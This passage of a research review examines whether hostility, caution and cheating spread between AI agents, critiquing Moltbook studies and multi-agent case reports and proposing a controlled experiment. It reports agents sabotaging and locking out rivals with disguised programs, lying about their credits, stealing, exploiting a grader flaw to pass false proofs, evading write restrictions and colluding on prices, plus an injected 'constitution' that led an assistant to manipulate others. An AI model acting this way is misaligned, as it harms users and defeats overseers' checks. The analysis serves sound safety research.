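The classifier agreed with human judgment on 84% of 300 texts, while three other classifiers agreed on only 39% to 62%. But Ben chaabane and colleagues used these texts to choose the best of the four, so its accuracy on other texts may be somewhat lower. Two word-based tools used by Gautam and colleagues rated 54% of posts in the archive neutral and 36% positive, whereas the classifier rated 80% neutral and 12% positive. The two studies cover slightly different periods, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

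Such errors could make the ten-point excess look smaller or larger than it is. If the classifier makes mistakes at random, it will mislabel some truly negative pairs and understate the resemblance between posts and replies. But if it labels technical phrases such as "kill the process" as negative, a post and reply that both contain them could count as a negative pair even when neither expresses a negative mood.

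Daily averages are even harder to interpret. The average sentiment of posts had a correlation of 0.550 with that of comments on the same day and 0.540 with that of comments on the next day. Ben chaabane and colleagues had expected contagion to make the next-day correlation larger. The result is weak evidence against contagion, because most discussions on Moltbook end within hours, and agents that picked up a mood from what they read would mostly show it on the same day.

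The next-day correlation isn't evidence for contagion either. If posts and comments both stay gloomy for several days, today's posts will resemble tomorrow's comments even if no agent reads the posts. A change to the whole site can also shift posts and comments together. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that a redesign of the agents' wake-up schedule after March 1 halved the number of daily posts. If the agents that then posted less had an unusual tone, the site's average tone would change even if no individual agent's tone did.

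### Hostility on Moltbook and Reddit

Feng and colleagues compared Moltbook with Reddit and found more joy and trust in agents' writing and more anger in people's. Open conflict was about equally common in posts on both sites but much more common in comments on Reddit.

Their Reddit sample wasn't matched to Moltbook by subject, and agents on Moltbook write a lot about AI systems and memory files, which may provoke less anger than the subjects people argue about. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) helps separate the effect of the subject from the effect of whether a person or an agent is writing, because it placed AI agents with human-like personas into discussions of real Reddit posts. The average toxicity score was 0.108 for the human comments, 0.035 for the agents with personas and 0.013 for Moltbook. So agents' comments were less toxic than people's even when they discussed the same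 posts. The difference between the two groups of agents may come from Moltbook's subjects, its agents' instructions or the models they run on.

Quarrels also have little chance to develop on Moltbook. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that comments there mostly go in one direction, while people on Reddit more often answer each other. In the data that Feng and colleagues used, only 2.9% of interacting pairs of agents had commented on each other's content.

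One paper found that most hostile comments on Moltbook received no reply, and inferred that agents avoid conflict. This inference is doubtful because very few comments of any kind receive a reply there. To show avoidance, the paper would need to compare how often hostile and friendly comments receive replies.

They did make such a comparison for the spread of conflict. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile early comment, the figure was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% after other early comments. They call this contagion, but they did no shuffle, and some topics attract hostility from everyone. Even after a peaceful early comment, hostility was three times as common as under peaceful posts in general, so the threads in the second comparison were probably more contentious from the start.

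The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. Ben chaabane and colleagues emphasize that most replies to negative content aren't negative, while Feng and colleagues emphasize that hostile posts receive more hostile comments than other posts do. Both patterns appear in both studies. In Feng's, 86% of the comments on hostile posts weren't hostile, and in Ben chaabane's, 30% of replies to negative content were negative, compared with 17% of replies to neutral content. Contagion could explain the resemblance between posts and replies, but neither study ruled out shared subjects or habitual tone.

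### Do agents change after they comment?

An agent's reply may reflect the post or comment it answers without any lasting change in the agent. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for lasting change by measuring whether an agent's own posts became more similar to a post after the agent commented on it. They compared windows of, for example, 20 posts before and after the comment. To account for news or trends that affect the whole site, they repeated the measurement with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

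On average, agents' posts did not become more similar to the posts they had commented on, and the results largely overlapped with the baseline. Li and colleagues conclude that agents interact without influencing each other. This is compatible with the ten-point excess, because the parent is in an agent's context when the agent writes the reply but may no longer be there the next time the agent runs.

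However, the test would miss several kinds of influence. It compared subject matter and wording, so it could miss an agent becoming angrier about its usual subjects. An effect on a single post would almost vanish in an average of 20. The data also ended on February 8, less than two weeks after the site opened, so only very active accounts could have written enough posts before and after a comment. The finding is evidence against large, lasting changes in what busy agents write about, but it provides little evidence about brief changes in tone.

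The studies disagree over whether upvotes change agents. Feng and colleagues compared each agent's posts before and after its most popular one. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the later posts matched the agent's self-description less well, which they attribute to the upvotes. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent's next posts became more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. They got almost the same result after shuffling the scores among each agent's posts, so they found no sign that agents learn from votes.

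The second study is more convincing because it has a baseline. Feng and colleagues had found that agents drift away from their descriptions during their first week, so later posts would tend to match the descriptions less well whether or not the agent had just had a popular post. Their data also include February 9, when agents published about 356,000 token commands, which match hardly any agent's description. The second study's data end on February 8. Comparing the drift after each agent's most popular post with the drift after a randomly chosen one, excluding token commands, would show whether popularity made any difference.

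## Case reports of conflict and drift between working agents

On Moltbook, agents can only post, vote and reply. Agents that share a computer or an economy can also delete each other's work, lock each other out or steal from each other. In 2026, several research groups described agents that did such things or broke rules together. Their case reports record events in detail, but most lack a control run, so it is often unclear whether a state spread from one agent to another or the agents were reacting to the same situation.

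### Three agents with incompatible orders

The best-documented case of hostility is a test in which three agents had orders to rewrite the same program in different languages. Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all three could access a fourth that held the program. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the test 120 times with each of several Claude models.

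The conflict could begin without ill will, because an agent that installed its own version would undo another's work. The agents soon concluded that someone was deliberately impeding them. They began to protect their own versions and attack the others' with increasingly aggressive self-copying programs. Some agents disguised these programs as another agent's work. One agent on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust version identify itself as the TypeScript one so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

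In many runs, one agent won by force, typically by revoking the others' access. In others, all but one gave up and refused to escalate, or all three agreed to a truce. Some conflicts never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. But agents on the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes locked the others out before backing down and making peace.

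Agents that made a truce often apologized in writing, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program perform best. The losers then dropped their own users' tasks, so users could go without what they had asked for even when the conflict ended peacefully.

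The conflicting orders explain why the agents got in each other's way, and retaliation can explain much of the escalation. An agent whose program keeps shutting down has good reason to find the cause and stop it, regardless of the tone of anyone's messages. Copies of one model may also turn to sabotage at about the same time without following each other. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

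Retaliation meets Ogburn's definition of contagion. But as in the three-player games, a general spread of hostility should also affect agents that had no part in the quarrel. Anthropic's test had no such agents, because every agent's orders conflicted with the others'. A rerun could add a fourth agent with a harmless job on the same machine, such as writing documentation. If the others attacked it although it had not interfered with them, or if it attacked them unprovoked, that would be evidence of more than retaliation.

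Another rerun could replace two of the agents with an ordinary scheduled job that restores the original program every few minutes. If the remaining agent escalated just as fast, interference alone would be enough to explain its behavior.

The models had the same kind of orders, but their conflicts ended very differently, so the orders alone don't determine the outcome. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to those models' failure to consider the other agents' goals. To test this, researchers could tell all three agents at the start that the others have different orders. If most of the sabotage disappeared, it was probably caused by a misunderstanding.

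The Cooperative AI Foundation argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. The turf war is a good example, since any one of these agents would presumably have done an ordinary programming job had it been alone on the machine.

### Claude agents in a mixed town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents constantly lose energy, need credits to recharge and die if they run out. They can vote on laws, publish blog posts and form relationships. They can also use tools described as illegal or criminal to punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.

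Every town had the same ten roles and the same rules. Four towns used a single model each. The fifth had three agents on Gemini, three on Grok, two on GPT-5-mini and two on Claude. The table combines the paper's figures with the crime counts from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
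|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |

The researchers ran each town "several times", but neither document gives the number. Both present one representative run of each town and state that the broad outcomes were consistent. Neither reports whether Claude agents also broke the law in the other runs of the mixed town. The company's report gives a total of 352 crimes in that town, but the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237.

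Emergence AI reports that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. The company says this suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but does not present it as a causal claim. In the paper's logs, the coercion came from one of the two Claude agents, a risk researcher named Kade, in one episode. On day 10, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade committed no other violations in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none.

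Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of those around it. Retaliation explains the episode at least as well, because Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home. Nobody committed arson in the all-Claude town, so Kade never faced the same provocation there.

Chance could also explain why Kade had no such episode in the all-Claude town. If it had one per 4,122 actions on average, it would get through the 1,826 actions it took there without one about 64% of the time. The other nine agents in that town also committed no crimes, which makes chance less likely. But they are weaker evidence about Kade, because they had different roles and Kade's instructions told it to take risks that others avoid.

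On another measure, Claude agents behaved worse among themselves. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious statements against the town's records and confirmed 18 deceptions in the all-Claude town, more than in any other. Typically, an agent that still had credits announced that it had none and would shut down. They confirmed no deceptions by the Claude agents in the mixed town, but this difference means little because they counted each message separately. The 29 messages they flagged in the all-Claude town came from about six episodes among ten agents, so we would expect only about one episode from the mixed town's two Claude agents. The theft in the mixed town was also a single episode, so it calls for the same caution.

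The change among Grok agents is larger. Their violations fell from 4.6 per 100 actions in the all-Grok town to 0.4 in the mixed town, which the researchers attribute to the restraining influence of a mostly law-abiding majority. But the Grok agents' roles also differed between the towns. The all-Grok average covers all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommend physical confrontations. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role.

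Violence in the all-Grok town was also largely retaliatory. Within hours of the start, one agent punched another, which hit back at once. A Grok agent with fewer Grok neighbors may have had fewer blows to return. That would be an effect of its neighbors, but it wouldn't mean that the agent had adopted their norms.

Crimes in the mixed town rose quickly, then leveled off when seven of the ten agents died, according to the company's report. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the leveling off may reflect growing restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

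To find out why Kade turned coercive, researchers could restart the mixed town many times from just before the fires. In some runs Flora would burn Kade's home, in others Flora would burn an empty building, and in the rest the simulator would burn Kade's home without any agent setting the fire. If Kade had adopted the town's norms, it should sometimes steal from agents that had done it no harm, even when its home was intact. If it was retaliating, it should steal only from Flora, and only after losing its home. The live news and weather that agents receive would have to be the same in every run.

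To explain the change among Grok agents, researchers would need repeated runs of both towns and should compare only agents with the same role.

### What one assistant passes to another

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six assistants with real tools in *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers tried to make the assistants misbehave over two weeks in February 2026. The assistants ran on OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents. They had email accounts and a chat server, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines and edit the files that held their instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

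In the clearest case of unsafe material passing between agents, a researcher persuaded an assistant called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text and added "holidays" with special instructions, one of which was to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher kept rewording the instructions until it complied. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and, following other instructions in the document, removed people from the server. It also shared the link with an agent called Jarvis and explained the document, without instructions to do so from the researcher or the text.

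Shapira and colleagues conclude that this extended the attacker's control to a second agent, but they don't report that Jarvis ever followed the document. Wu and colleagues distinguish between unsafe material reaching an agent and the agent acting on it, and only the first is known to have happened here. Researchers could repeat the test with Jarvis receiving the link from Ash in some runs, from a stranger in others and not at all in the rest. Counting how often Jarvis then followed a new holiday's instructions would show whether another agent's recommendation makes a difference.

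In the same study, however, one agent refused to post a coded message designed to spread from agent to agent, because it decoded the text and recognized an attempt to steal data. An ordinary-looking set of rules may spread more easily than an obvious attack, but two cases aren't enough to establish that.

Caution also seemed to pass between agents. A researcher separately asked the two Claude assistants, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would stop complying.

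The two assistants ran on the same model and at first acted differently, so their later agreement is harder to attribute to the model alone. Doug's message very probably changed what Mira wrote. But Mira also learned from it that Doug had received the same request, so Mira may have been responding to that evidence rather than adopting Doug's caution. The change may not have lasted, because Shapira and colleagues found no record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. Researchers could test these possibilities by restarting Mira from a point before it read Doug's message, replacing the warning with a plain statement that Doug had received the same request, and making a similar request the next day.

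In another case, the same pair received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both immediately rejected the claim. They then checked it by asking the chat account that the impostor supposedly controlled, and praised each other's judgment. Shapira and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber. But the assistants had already reached the same conclusion separately, so they could have influenced only each other's later confidence. Repeating the test with the shared channel closed would show whether they were just as confident without it.

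Harmless skills can spread in the same way. At a person's request, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers from a site that blocked many automated requests. Doug's first suggestions failed on Mira's machine, but one of its alternatives worked. Shapira and colleagues warn that agents could also pass on unsafe practices this way.

### Cheating in a research swarm

A Google DeepMind experiment by Paglieri and colleagues produced cheating on a larger scale, without anyone deliberately introducing it. According to the newsletter *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages, and read every accepted solution in a shared library.

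In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automated grader, and over the next 27 minutes the swarm used it to pass off false solutions to the other 34. Clark reports that nine agents used the trick readily, five used it after hesitating, 24 refused and protested, and 62 never noticed. Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, but they did so on almost half of the problems, so a count of false solutions would greatly overstate how many agents had changed their behavior.

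The speed suggests that agents were copying each other. If they had been discovering the flaw independently at a steady rate, then after one discovery in 57 minutes we would expect only about half a discovery in the next 27. But the rate may not have been steady, because the easier problems had probably run out by then, making honest work less likely to succeed for all the agents at about the same time.

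Competition added to the pressure, because a solved problem disappeared from the pool. Some agents that had been working honestly switched to cheating after others used the trick to take their problems. Others saw that the grader had accepted false proofs and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Other agents' cheating influenced both groups, but only the second group's response depended on seeing that a cheat was accepted. Vaid's experiments with planted records make copying a very plausible part of the explanation.

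To separate these causes, researchers could restart the swarm just after the first cheat and, in half the runs, keep that solution out of the library and the agents' messages. If just as many agents cheated in those runs, they must have been finding the trick themselves. In further runs, researchers could keep problems open after an agent had solved them, so that a cheat no longer took work away from other agents. A drop in cheating would then show that competition mattered.

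The protests may have spread too. One agent demanded that the organizers disqualify the cheaters and refused to work until they did, and another complained on the public board. But all the agents ran on the same model, so they may have objected independently when they saw the false proofs. Their protests didn't stop the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the complaints at the time, and the agents had no way to remove false solutions from the library.

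### Unplanned channels and missing rates

Case reports are good at revealing channels that nobody had planned for, because one clear example is enough to show that something can happen. Clark describes an incident in mid-June 2026 in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to read the web but not write to it. They found a way to write through their reading tool and left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, where they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. A controlled experiment that closed only the agents' official chat would have missed this channel.

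Anthropic found another case in a pricing game among three to eight AI sellers with identical costs. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without a direct channel, by using a public list. Copies with the same costs might choose similar prices anyway, so a useful test would be to show one seller a false list and see whether it changed its price to match.

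Case reports also show how a monitor could mistake one agent for two. One of the assistants in *Agents of Chaos* read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second copy of itself had written them, and began posting its source code to compare. Software that looked for matching messages might have reported that two agents were influencing each other.

However, we can't estimate how often such things happen from striking incidents alone. Shapira and colleagues say they did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Anthropic's 120 runs per model do provide rates, but only for a situation designed to cause conflict. To estimate how often working agents fight, we would need to know how often agents with conflicting orders share a machine, including the times when nothing happens. The companies that run the agents are best placed to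 count those cases, if their logs also cover uneventful work.

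## Designing an experiment that separates contagion from shared context

Most of the reruns suggested for these cases change what one agent learns from another and keep everything else the same. A full experiment can apply that idea to the narrower question of whether one alarmed agent makes a team of coding agents more willing to skip safety checks. The closest real example is a study of cheating, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran 420 teams of three agents with a scripted fourth teammate, which admitted to cheating, reported a faulty test honestly or said nothing. Several of their solutions, and one early mistake, are relevant to an experiment on alarm.

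### The task and its timing

Suppose four agents running on the same model are updating an online shop in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where they can't affect real customers. Each agent has an hour to deploy its part of the update. Before deploying, it must run a safety check, which takes ten minutes and confirms that a backup of the customer records works. The deployment command has an option that skips the check. The outcome is whether an agent deploys without running the check, which researchers can read from the computer's log without interpreting what the agent wrote.

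Agents must skip the check sometimes but not always, or there is little room for an effect. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every case, so no teammate could have made it cheat more. Researchers can adjust the deadline in a pilot until agents without an alarmed teammate skip the check perhaps 20% of the time.

The pilot should also test whether the message arrives in time. In the first pilot by Ozer and colleagues, 36 agents submitted their work before they noticed the teammate's message, and they never read it. The researchers then made the new-message notice appear earlier, but 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the main experiment still wrote the cheat before the teammate spoke. In the online shop, the alarmed message has to arrive after an agent has started work but before it decides about the check.

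### Random teams, a seed and a muted channel

A program randomly assigns each agent's role, its part of the shop and any extra instructions, and randomly chooses which agents share a chat. This blocks the path through hidden traits in the causal graph by Shalizi and Thomas, because the alarmed agent is no more likely than any other to have anxious teammates.

Random assignment doesn't remove a shared environment, so researchers should use the same files, logs and planned errors in every condition, and run the conditions side by side so that an outage or a model update affects them all. With few teams, one condition could still get harder tasks by chance. Ozer and colleagues prevented this by using the same task assignments in every condition.

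In half the teams, one agent, the seed, is given instructions that make it anxious, while in the rest that agent has ordinary instructions. The teams without a seed show how often agents skip the check because of the deadline, the task or the model's own habits. Comparing them with the seeded teams rules out those causes as explanations for any difference, but it doesn't show whether the seed affected its teammates through its messages or its code.

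*Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (Taylor and Eckles, 2017) distinguishes between treating individuals and treating the links between them. Giving an agent anxious instructions treats an individual, and the instructions may not work, as when Durupinar's GPT-4o mini seeds did not stay panicked. Researchers should still include teams whose seeds calm down in the main comparison. Whether a seed stays alarmed may depend on its teammates, so dropping these teams would undo the random assignment.

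Muting applies a treatment to the link between agents. In half of the seeded teams and half of the unseeded teams, the program withholds messages from the agent in the seed's position but delivers everyone else's. This is more precise than Durupinar's muted control, which hid calm neighbors as well as alarmed ones. Taylor and Eckles describe a similar Facebook experiment on people whose friends had already liked a page. It randomly varied whether a friend's name appeared beside an advertisement.

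The results might look like the invented figures below. Each figure is the share of ordinary agents that skip the check, excluding the agent in the seed's position.

| Team | Messages delivered | Messages withheld |
|---|---|---|
| With an alarmed seed | 45% | 24% |
| Without a seed | 20% | 20% |

The seed raises skipping by 25 points when its teammates can read its messages and by 4 points when they can't, so about 21 of the 25 points depend on the messages. If the other 4 points are more than chance, the seed also influenced its teammates another way, perhaps through the code. Muting the seed can't show whether teammates responded to the alarm in its messages or to the information in them.

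### The same facts in two tones

To separate the effect of alarm from the effect of information, the researchers restart an ordinary agent many times from just before it reads the chat. In each run, they add a calm message, an alarmed message or no message. The calm message might be: "The update failed twice on the test server. We don't know why yet. The deadline is still five o'clock." The alarmed one might be: "The update has failed TWICE on the test server and we have no idea why! The deadline is STILL five o'clock!"

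Because everything else in the context is identical, hidden traits and earlier events can't explain a difference between the branches. Neither message mentions skipping the check, so neither teaches the agent a method or gives it permission. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, by contrast, the cheating teammate said in one message that it had cheated, explained how and added that everyone does it. Their main comparison shows that the message had an effect, but not which part of it caused the effect.

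Tone can't be separated completely from information, because an agent may reasonably infer from capital letters that the problem is serious. The researchers can limit this inference by putting a full description of the failure in a log that every agent reads first, so that the tone adds little. They can also ask people who don't know the study's purpose to list what they infer from each message. If these readers infer more danger from the alarmed version, the comparison still mixes mood with information. The researchers also need many pairs of messages, since a difference between the effects of two messages might come from one odd phrase.

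In the next control, the agent sees the same texts presented as its own earlier notes. In Vaid's version of this test, the name attached to a cheat made only a modest difference. This version varies both the tone and the supposed author. The figures for how often agents skip the check are again invented.

| What the agent reads | From a teammate | From its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Calm message | 30% | 29% |
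| Alarmed message | 42% | 40% |

If agents skip the check 20% of the time without any message, the facts add about 10 percentage points and the alarmed tone about 12 more. The tone matters almost as much in the agent's own notes, so these figures would be evidence against an explanation based on loyalty or pressure from a teammate. As in Vaid's experiments, the effect would still count as contagion. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may trust its own notes more than a stranger's message, or notice that they don't sound like its usual writing.

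### An outcome that the message can't change

The researchers should also measure something that contagion couldn't affect. For example, they could give each agent in the live teams a short check to complete before the chat opens. If agents in seeded teams also skip that check more often, their later behavior can't be attributed to the seed's messages. The cause may be chance, unequal tasks or a software fault.

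That early check can't reveal faults that begin after the chat opens. For example, an alarmed seed might run so many tests that it slows the computer, which would make the safety check take longer and give every agent a better reason to skip it. A script that runs the safety check at fixed times would reveal this. If the check takes longer in seeded teams, some of the effect may come from the computer's load. Neither the early check nor the scripted one can rule out a real reaction to facts in the message, so the two tones are still necessary.

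### Passing the alarm to another agent

So far, the design could show that an agent responds to alarm, but not that the alarm spreads further. To test this, the researchers have agent B read the seed's messages and agent C read only B's. They collect what B writes after reading a calm message and after reading an alarmed one, then give these texts to copies of C that start from the same saved state. If C skips the check more often after reading what B wrote in response to the alarmed message, the effect has passed through B.

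B may have forwarded the seed's message, in which case C would be reacting to the seed's own words. A second version of the test should therefore remove quotations and close copies of that message. Even then, B might have told C to skip the check to save time. That would be an instruction, so the researchers need to read B's texts before concluding that a mood has spread.

Ozer and colleagues planned to test for spread among their three unscripted agents, but only 60 of 1,260 agents posted. Among DeepSeek agents in teams where another unscripted agent had posted, 30 of the 46 that read such a post cheated, as did 15 of the 25 that didn't read one. The groups are small, and the agents chose whether to read, so this comparison provides little evidence about spread. In the online shop, the experiment could require every agent to write a handover note for the next one. Some teams should work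 without that rule, because compulsory notes let alarm spread between agents that might otherwise have written nothing.

Onward spread is also hard to detect because the effect weakens at each step. Suppose one in five agents that read an alarmed message writes an alarmed note, and that note raises C's rate of skipping by 25 percentage points. C's average rate across all runs then rises by only 5 points. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% with 80% probability takes about 1,090 independent runs in each condition.

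### Interference, and why the run is the unit

In an ordinary drug trial, one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient, so researchers can compare individuals. Agents in a shared chat do affect one another, which statisticians call interference. Suppose agents in teams without a seed skip the check 20% of the time, while alarmed seeds skip it 60% of the time and their ordinary teammates 40%. The anxious instructions then add 40 points to the seed's own rate, counting any effect the teammates have on it, and the seed adds 20 points to each teammate's. Comparing seeds only with their teammates would put the effect of the instructions at 20 points, because the seed has already raised the teammates' rate.

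Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, build on a two-stage solution that the biostatisticians Hudgens and Halloran developed in 2008. Researchers first decide at random which groups will receive a treatment, or how much of it, and then choose individuals within those groups. Comparing untreated members of treated groups with members of untreated groups gives the spillover, which in the online shop is the seed's effect on its teammates. Aronow and Samii analyze an anti-conflict program for which schools were drawn at random, and then students within those schools.

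Researchers should fix the number of seeds per team in the first stage. If the program instead made each of an agent's ten teammates alarmed independently with probability one half, all ten would be alarmed in fewer than one in a thousand teams, and researchers would learn almost nothing about that situation.

The two-stage comparison assumes that groups don't affect one another. In one large network, researchers need what Aronow and Samii call an exposure mapping, a rule that turns the random assignment into what each agent was exposed to. The rule might distinguish agents with the seed as a neighbor, agents two links away and the rest. If researchers place one seed at random among 256 agents, an agent with 6 neighbors has a 2.3% chance of being next to it, and one with 12 has a 4.7% chance. Well-connected agents are therefore overrepresented among those exposed. Researchers correct for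 this by weighting each agent by one divided by its probability of exposure. The correction depends on the rule being right. If alarm also travels three links, some agents counted as unexposed have been affected.

Interference also reduces how much a large team can tell researchers. When agents affect one another or share a context, their outcomes are correlated, and each additional agent partly repeats information that the others have already supplied. Ogburn expresses this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average. If every pair among *n* agents has the same correlation *r*, it is

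$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For 256 agents and a correlation *r* of 0.1, the effective sample size is 256/26.5, or about 10. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, or 10. If 30% of the 256 agents skip the check, a researcher who treats them as independent will report a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 29 points.

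Many small teams are much more informative than one large one. With the same correlation within teams, 100 teams of three ordinary agents provide about as much information as 250 independent observations, while a single team of 300 provides about as much as 10. A single run also can't show how strongly its agents move together, because an event that makes them all more alarmed just looks like a higher average. Vaid's comparison of network types was uncertain because it had only 12 networks.

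The run is therefore the unit to randomize and count. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in skipping from 20% to 35%, an experiment needs about 54 teams in each condition if *r* is 0.1 within teams, and about 90 if *r* is 0.5. Running this many teams can be inexpensive. Ozer and colleagues ran 420 teams for $51 in model fees, plus $26 for the models that judged the texts.

The same rule applies to restarts. Restarting one saved state 500 times gives a precise estimate for that state but little evidence about other situations. Restarting 100 states five times each would make better use of the same number of runs.

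To test the result, researchers can shuffle the labels "seed" and "no seed" among the teams thousands of times and count how often the shuffled difference is as large as the real one. This test can give false positives for spillovers far too often if the shuffle wrongly assumes that the treatment has no direct effect on those who receive it. Taylor and Eckles criticize a 2012 Facebook experiment on voting for making this assumption about its messages, although the study had found a direct effect. Analyzing only the ordinary agents avoids the problem here, because their own instructions don't depend on whether the team has a seed.

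### The Contagion Tensor

A good design still needs a measure that responds to influence between agents. Liu (2026), in *The Contagion Tensor*, proposes a general one, published in June 2026. A tensor here is a table of numbers with three dimensions: the kind of input (text or images), the agent and the time step. Each entry records how far an agent's spread of answers over a set of categories is from uniform, meaning equally divided among them. The distance is 0 for a uniform spread and can't exceed 1. The main result is the ratio

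$$\text{CAF}=\frac{\text{average distance in the condition of interest}}{\text{average distance in the baseline}}$$

where CAF stands for "coupling amplification factor". A value above 1 is supposed to show that interaction has amplified the agents' tendencies, and a value below 1 that their outputs have converged.

The distance from uniform describes each agent separately. Two agents that always choose the same category get the same score as two that always choose opposite ones. In the online shop, a common deadline could move every agent away from uniform even if the agents exchanged no messages. The ratio can support a claim about influence only if the baseline differs in nothing except communication.

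Liu's experiments also model communication as averaging rather than as an exchange of messages. At every third step, a program moves each agent's distribution 30% of the way towards the group's average. This can never increase the agents' average distance from a uniform distribution, and it usually reduces it when the agents differ. With five different personas on a DeepSeek model, the ratio was 0.88, which Liu interprets as convergence. The averaging alone could have produced that result, even if no agent responded to another.

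Liu's most useful experiment shows a similar problem in a simulation. Conditions with images had an average ratio of 1.40, which looked like amplification. But one module in the simulator added noise and a shift to the answers whenever the input was an image. When Liu switched off only that module, the ratio fell to 0.87. With the module on, agents that didn't communicate had ratios of about 1.5, so the apparent amplification didn't come from communication.

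The paper's own audit rejects three claims from earlier experiments:

- The claim that a network's structure predicts how strongly outputs affect one another failed against a comparison without real coupling (p = 0.59).
- The claim that combining images and text amplifies the effect had no proper baseline, and the "images" were text descriptions.
- The claim that authority amplifies the effect over time gave values anywhere from 0 to 15, depending on the version of the experiment.

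Liu accepts one positive result from a real model, GPT-4o mini, which had a ratio of 1.72 with real images and 1.02 with text. But the paper reports no run in which that model saw the images without communicating, and in the simulation, images alone had raised the score. The 1.72 may therefore reflect how the model responds to images rather than how agents affect each other.

Liu also offers a version that compares agents directly with one another, which fits the name better. However, one table in the paper gives a value of 1.02 for the five-agent text condition, which suggests no effect, and another gives 0.76 for the same condition, which suggests substantial convergence.

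The test with the module is worth copying. If software summarizes the chat for the coding agents and marks some messages as urgent, the researchers should switch it off and see whether the effect remains. They can also run their whole analysis on fake data. For the online shop, they could invent teams whose members skip the check at random 20% of the time. If the analysis regularly finds contagion among them, it is faulty. *Contagion Networks* (2026) describes a control of this kind, which replaced every language-model evaluator with a coin flip, but its estimates of contagion between pairs of agents come from only two repetitions.

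### Judges, models and plans

The log records who skipped the check, but judges have to decide whether a message sounds alarmed. They shouldn't know which condition or model a text came from. They also need to ignore quotations, because an agent that repeats the seed's words may be disagreeing with them. Ozer and colleagues marked quoted text, used AI models from two companies as judges, and had people settle disagreements and check a sample.

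The judges agreed on 93% of decisions about whether a cheating agent had described cheating as normal. That figure overstates their reliability, because such claims were rare and two judges who always answered "no" would also agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. A logged action is therefore a safer main outcome than a judgment of this kind.

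The experiment should cover several model families and report each one separately, because an average depends heavily on which models the researchers include. Ozer and colleagues found that a cheating teammate raised the overall rate of cheating only from 63% to 66%, but DeepSeek's rate rose from 78% to 98%, Kimi's fell from 83% to 77%, and the two Claude models never cheated.

Before the main run, the researchers should publish the main outcome, the comparisons, the number of runs and the rules for excluding data. If they tried five independent comparisons without such a plan, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. A published plan also keeps failed predictions visible. Ozer and colleagues predicted that agents would discuss their tasks less if they thought an auditor was reading the chat, but the share that discussed them rose from 3.2%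 to 6.3%.

### Control and realism

A replay gives the cleanest comparison but is the least like ordinary work. The agent reads one message at a chosen moment, and nobody answers if it asks a question, whereas real teammates can correct a false alarm or make it worse. Agents at work may also ignore the chat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did throughout the study by Ozer and colleagues. A replay that places the message directly in the context measures how alarm affects an agent that has read it, while a test with a live team also measures how often agents read such messages.

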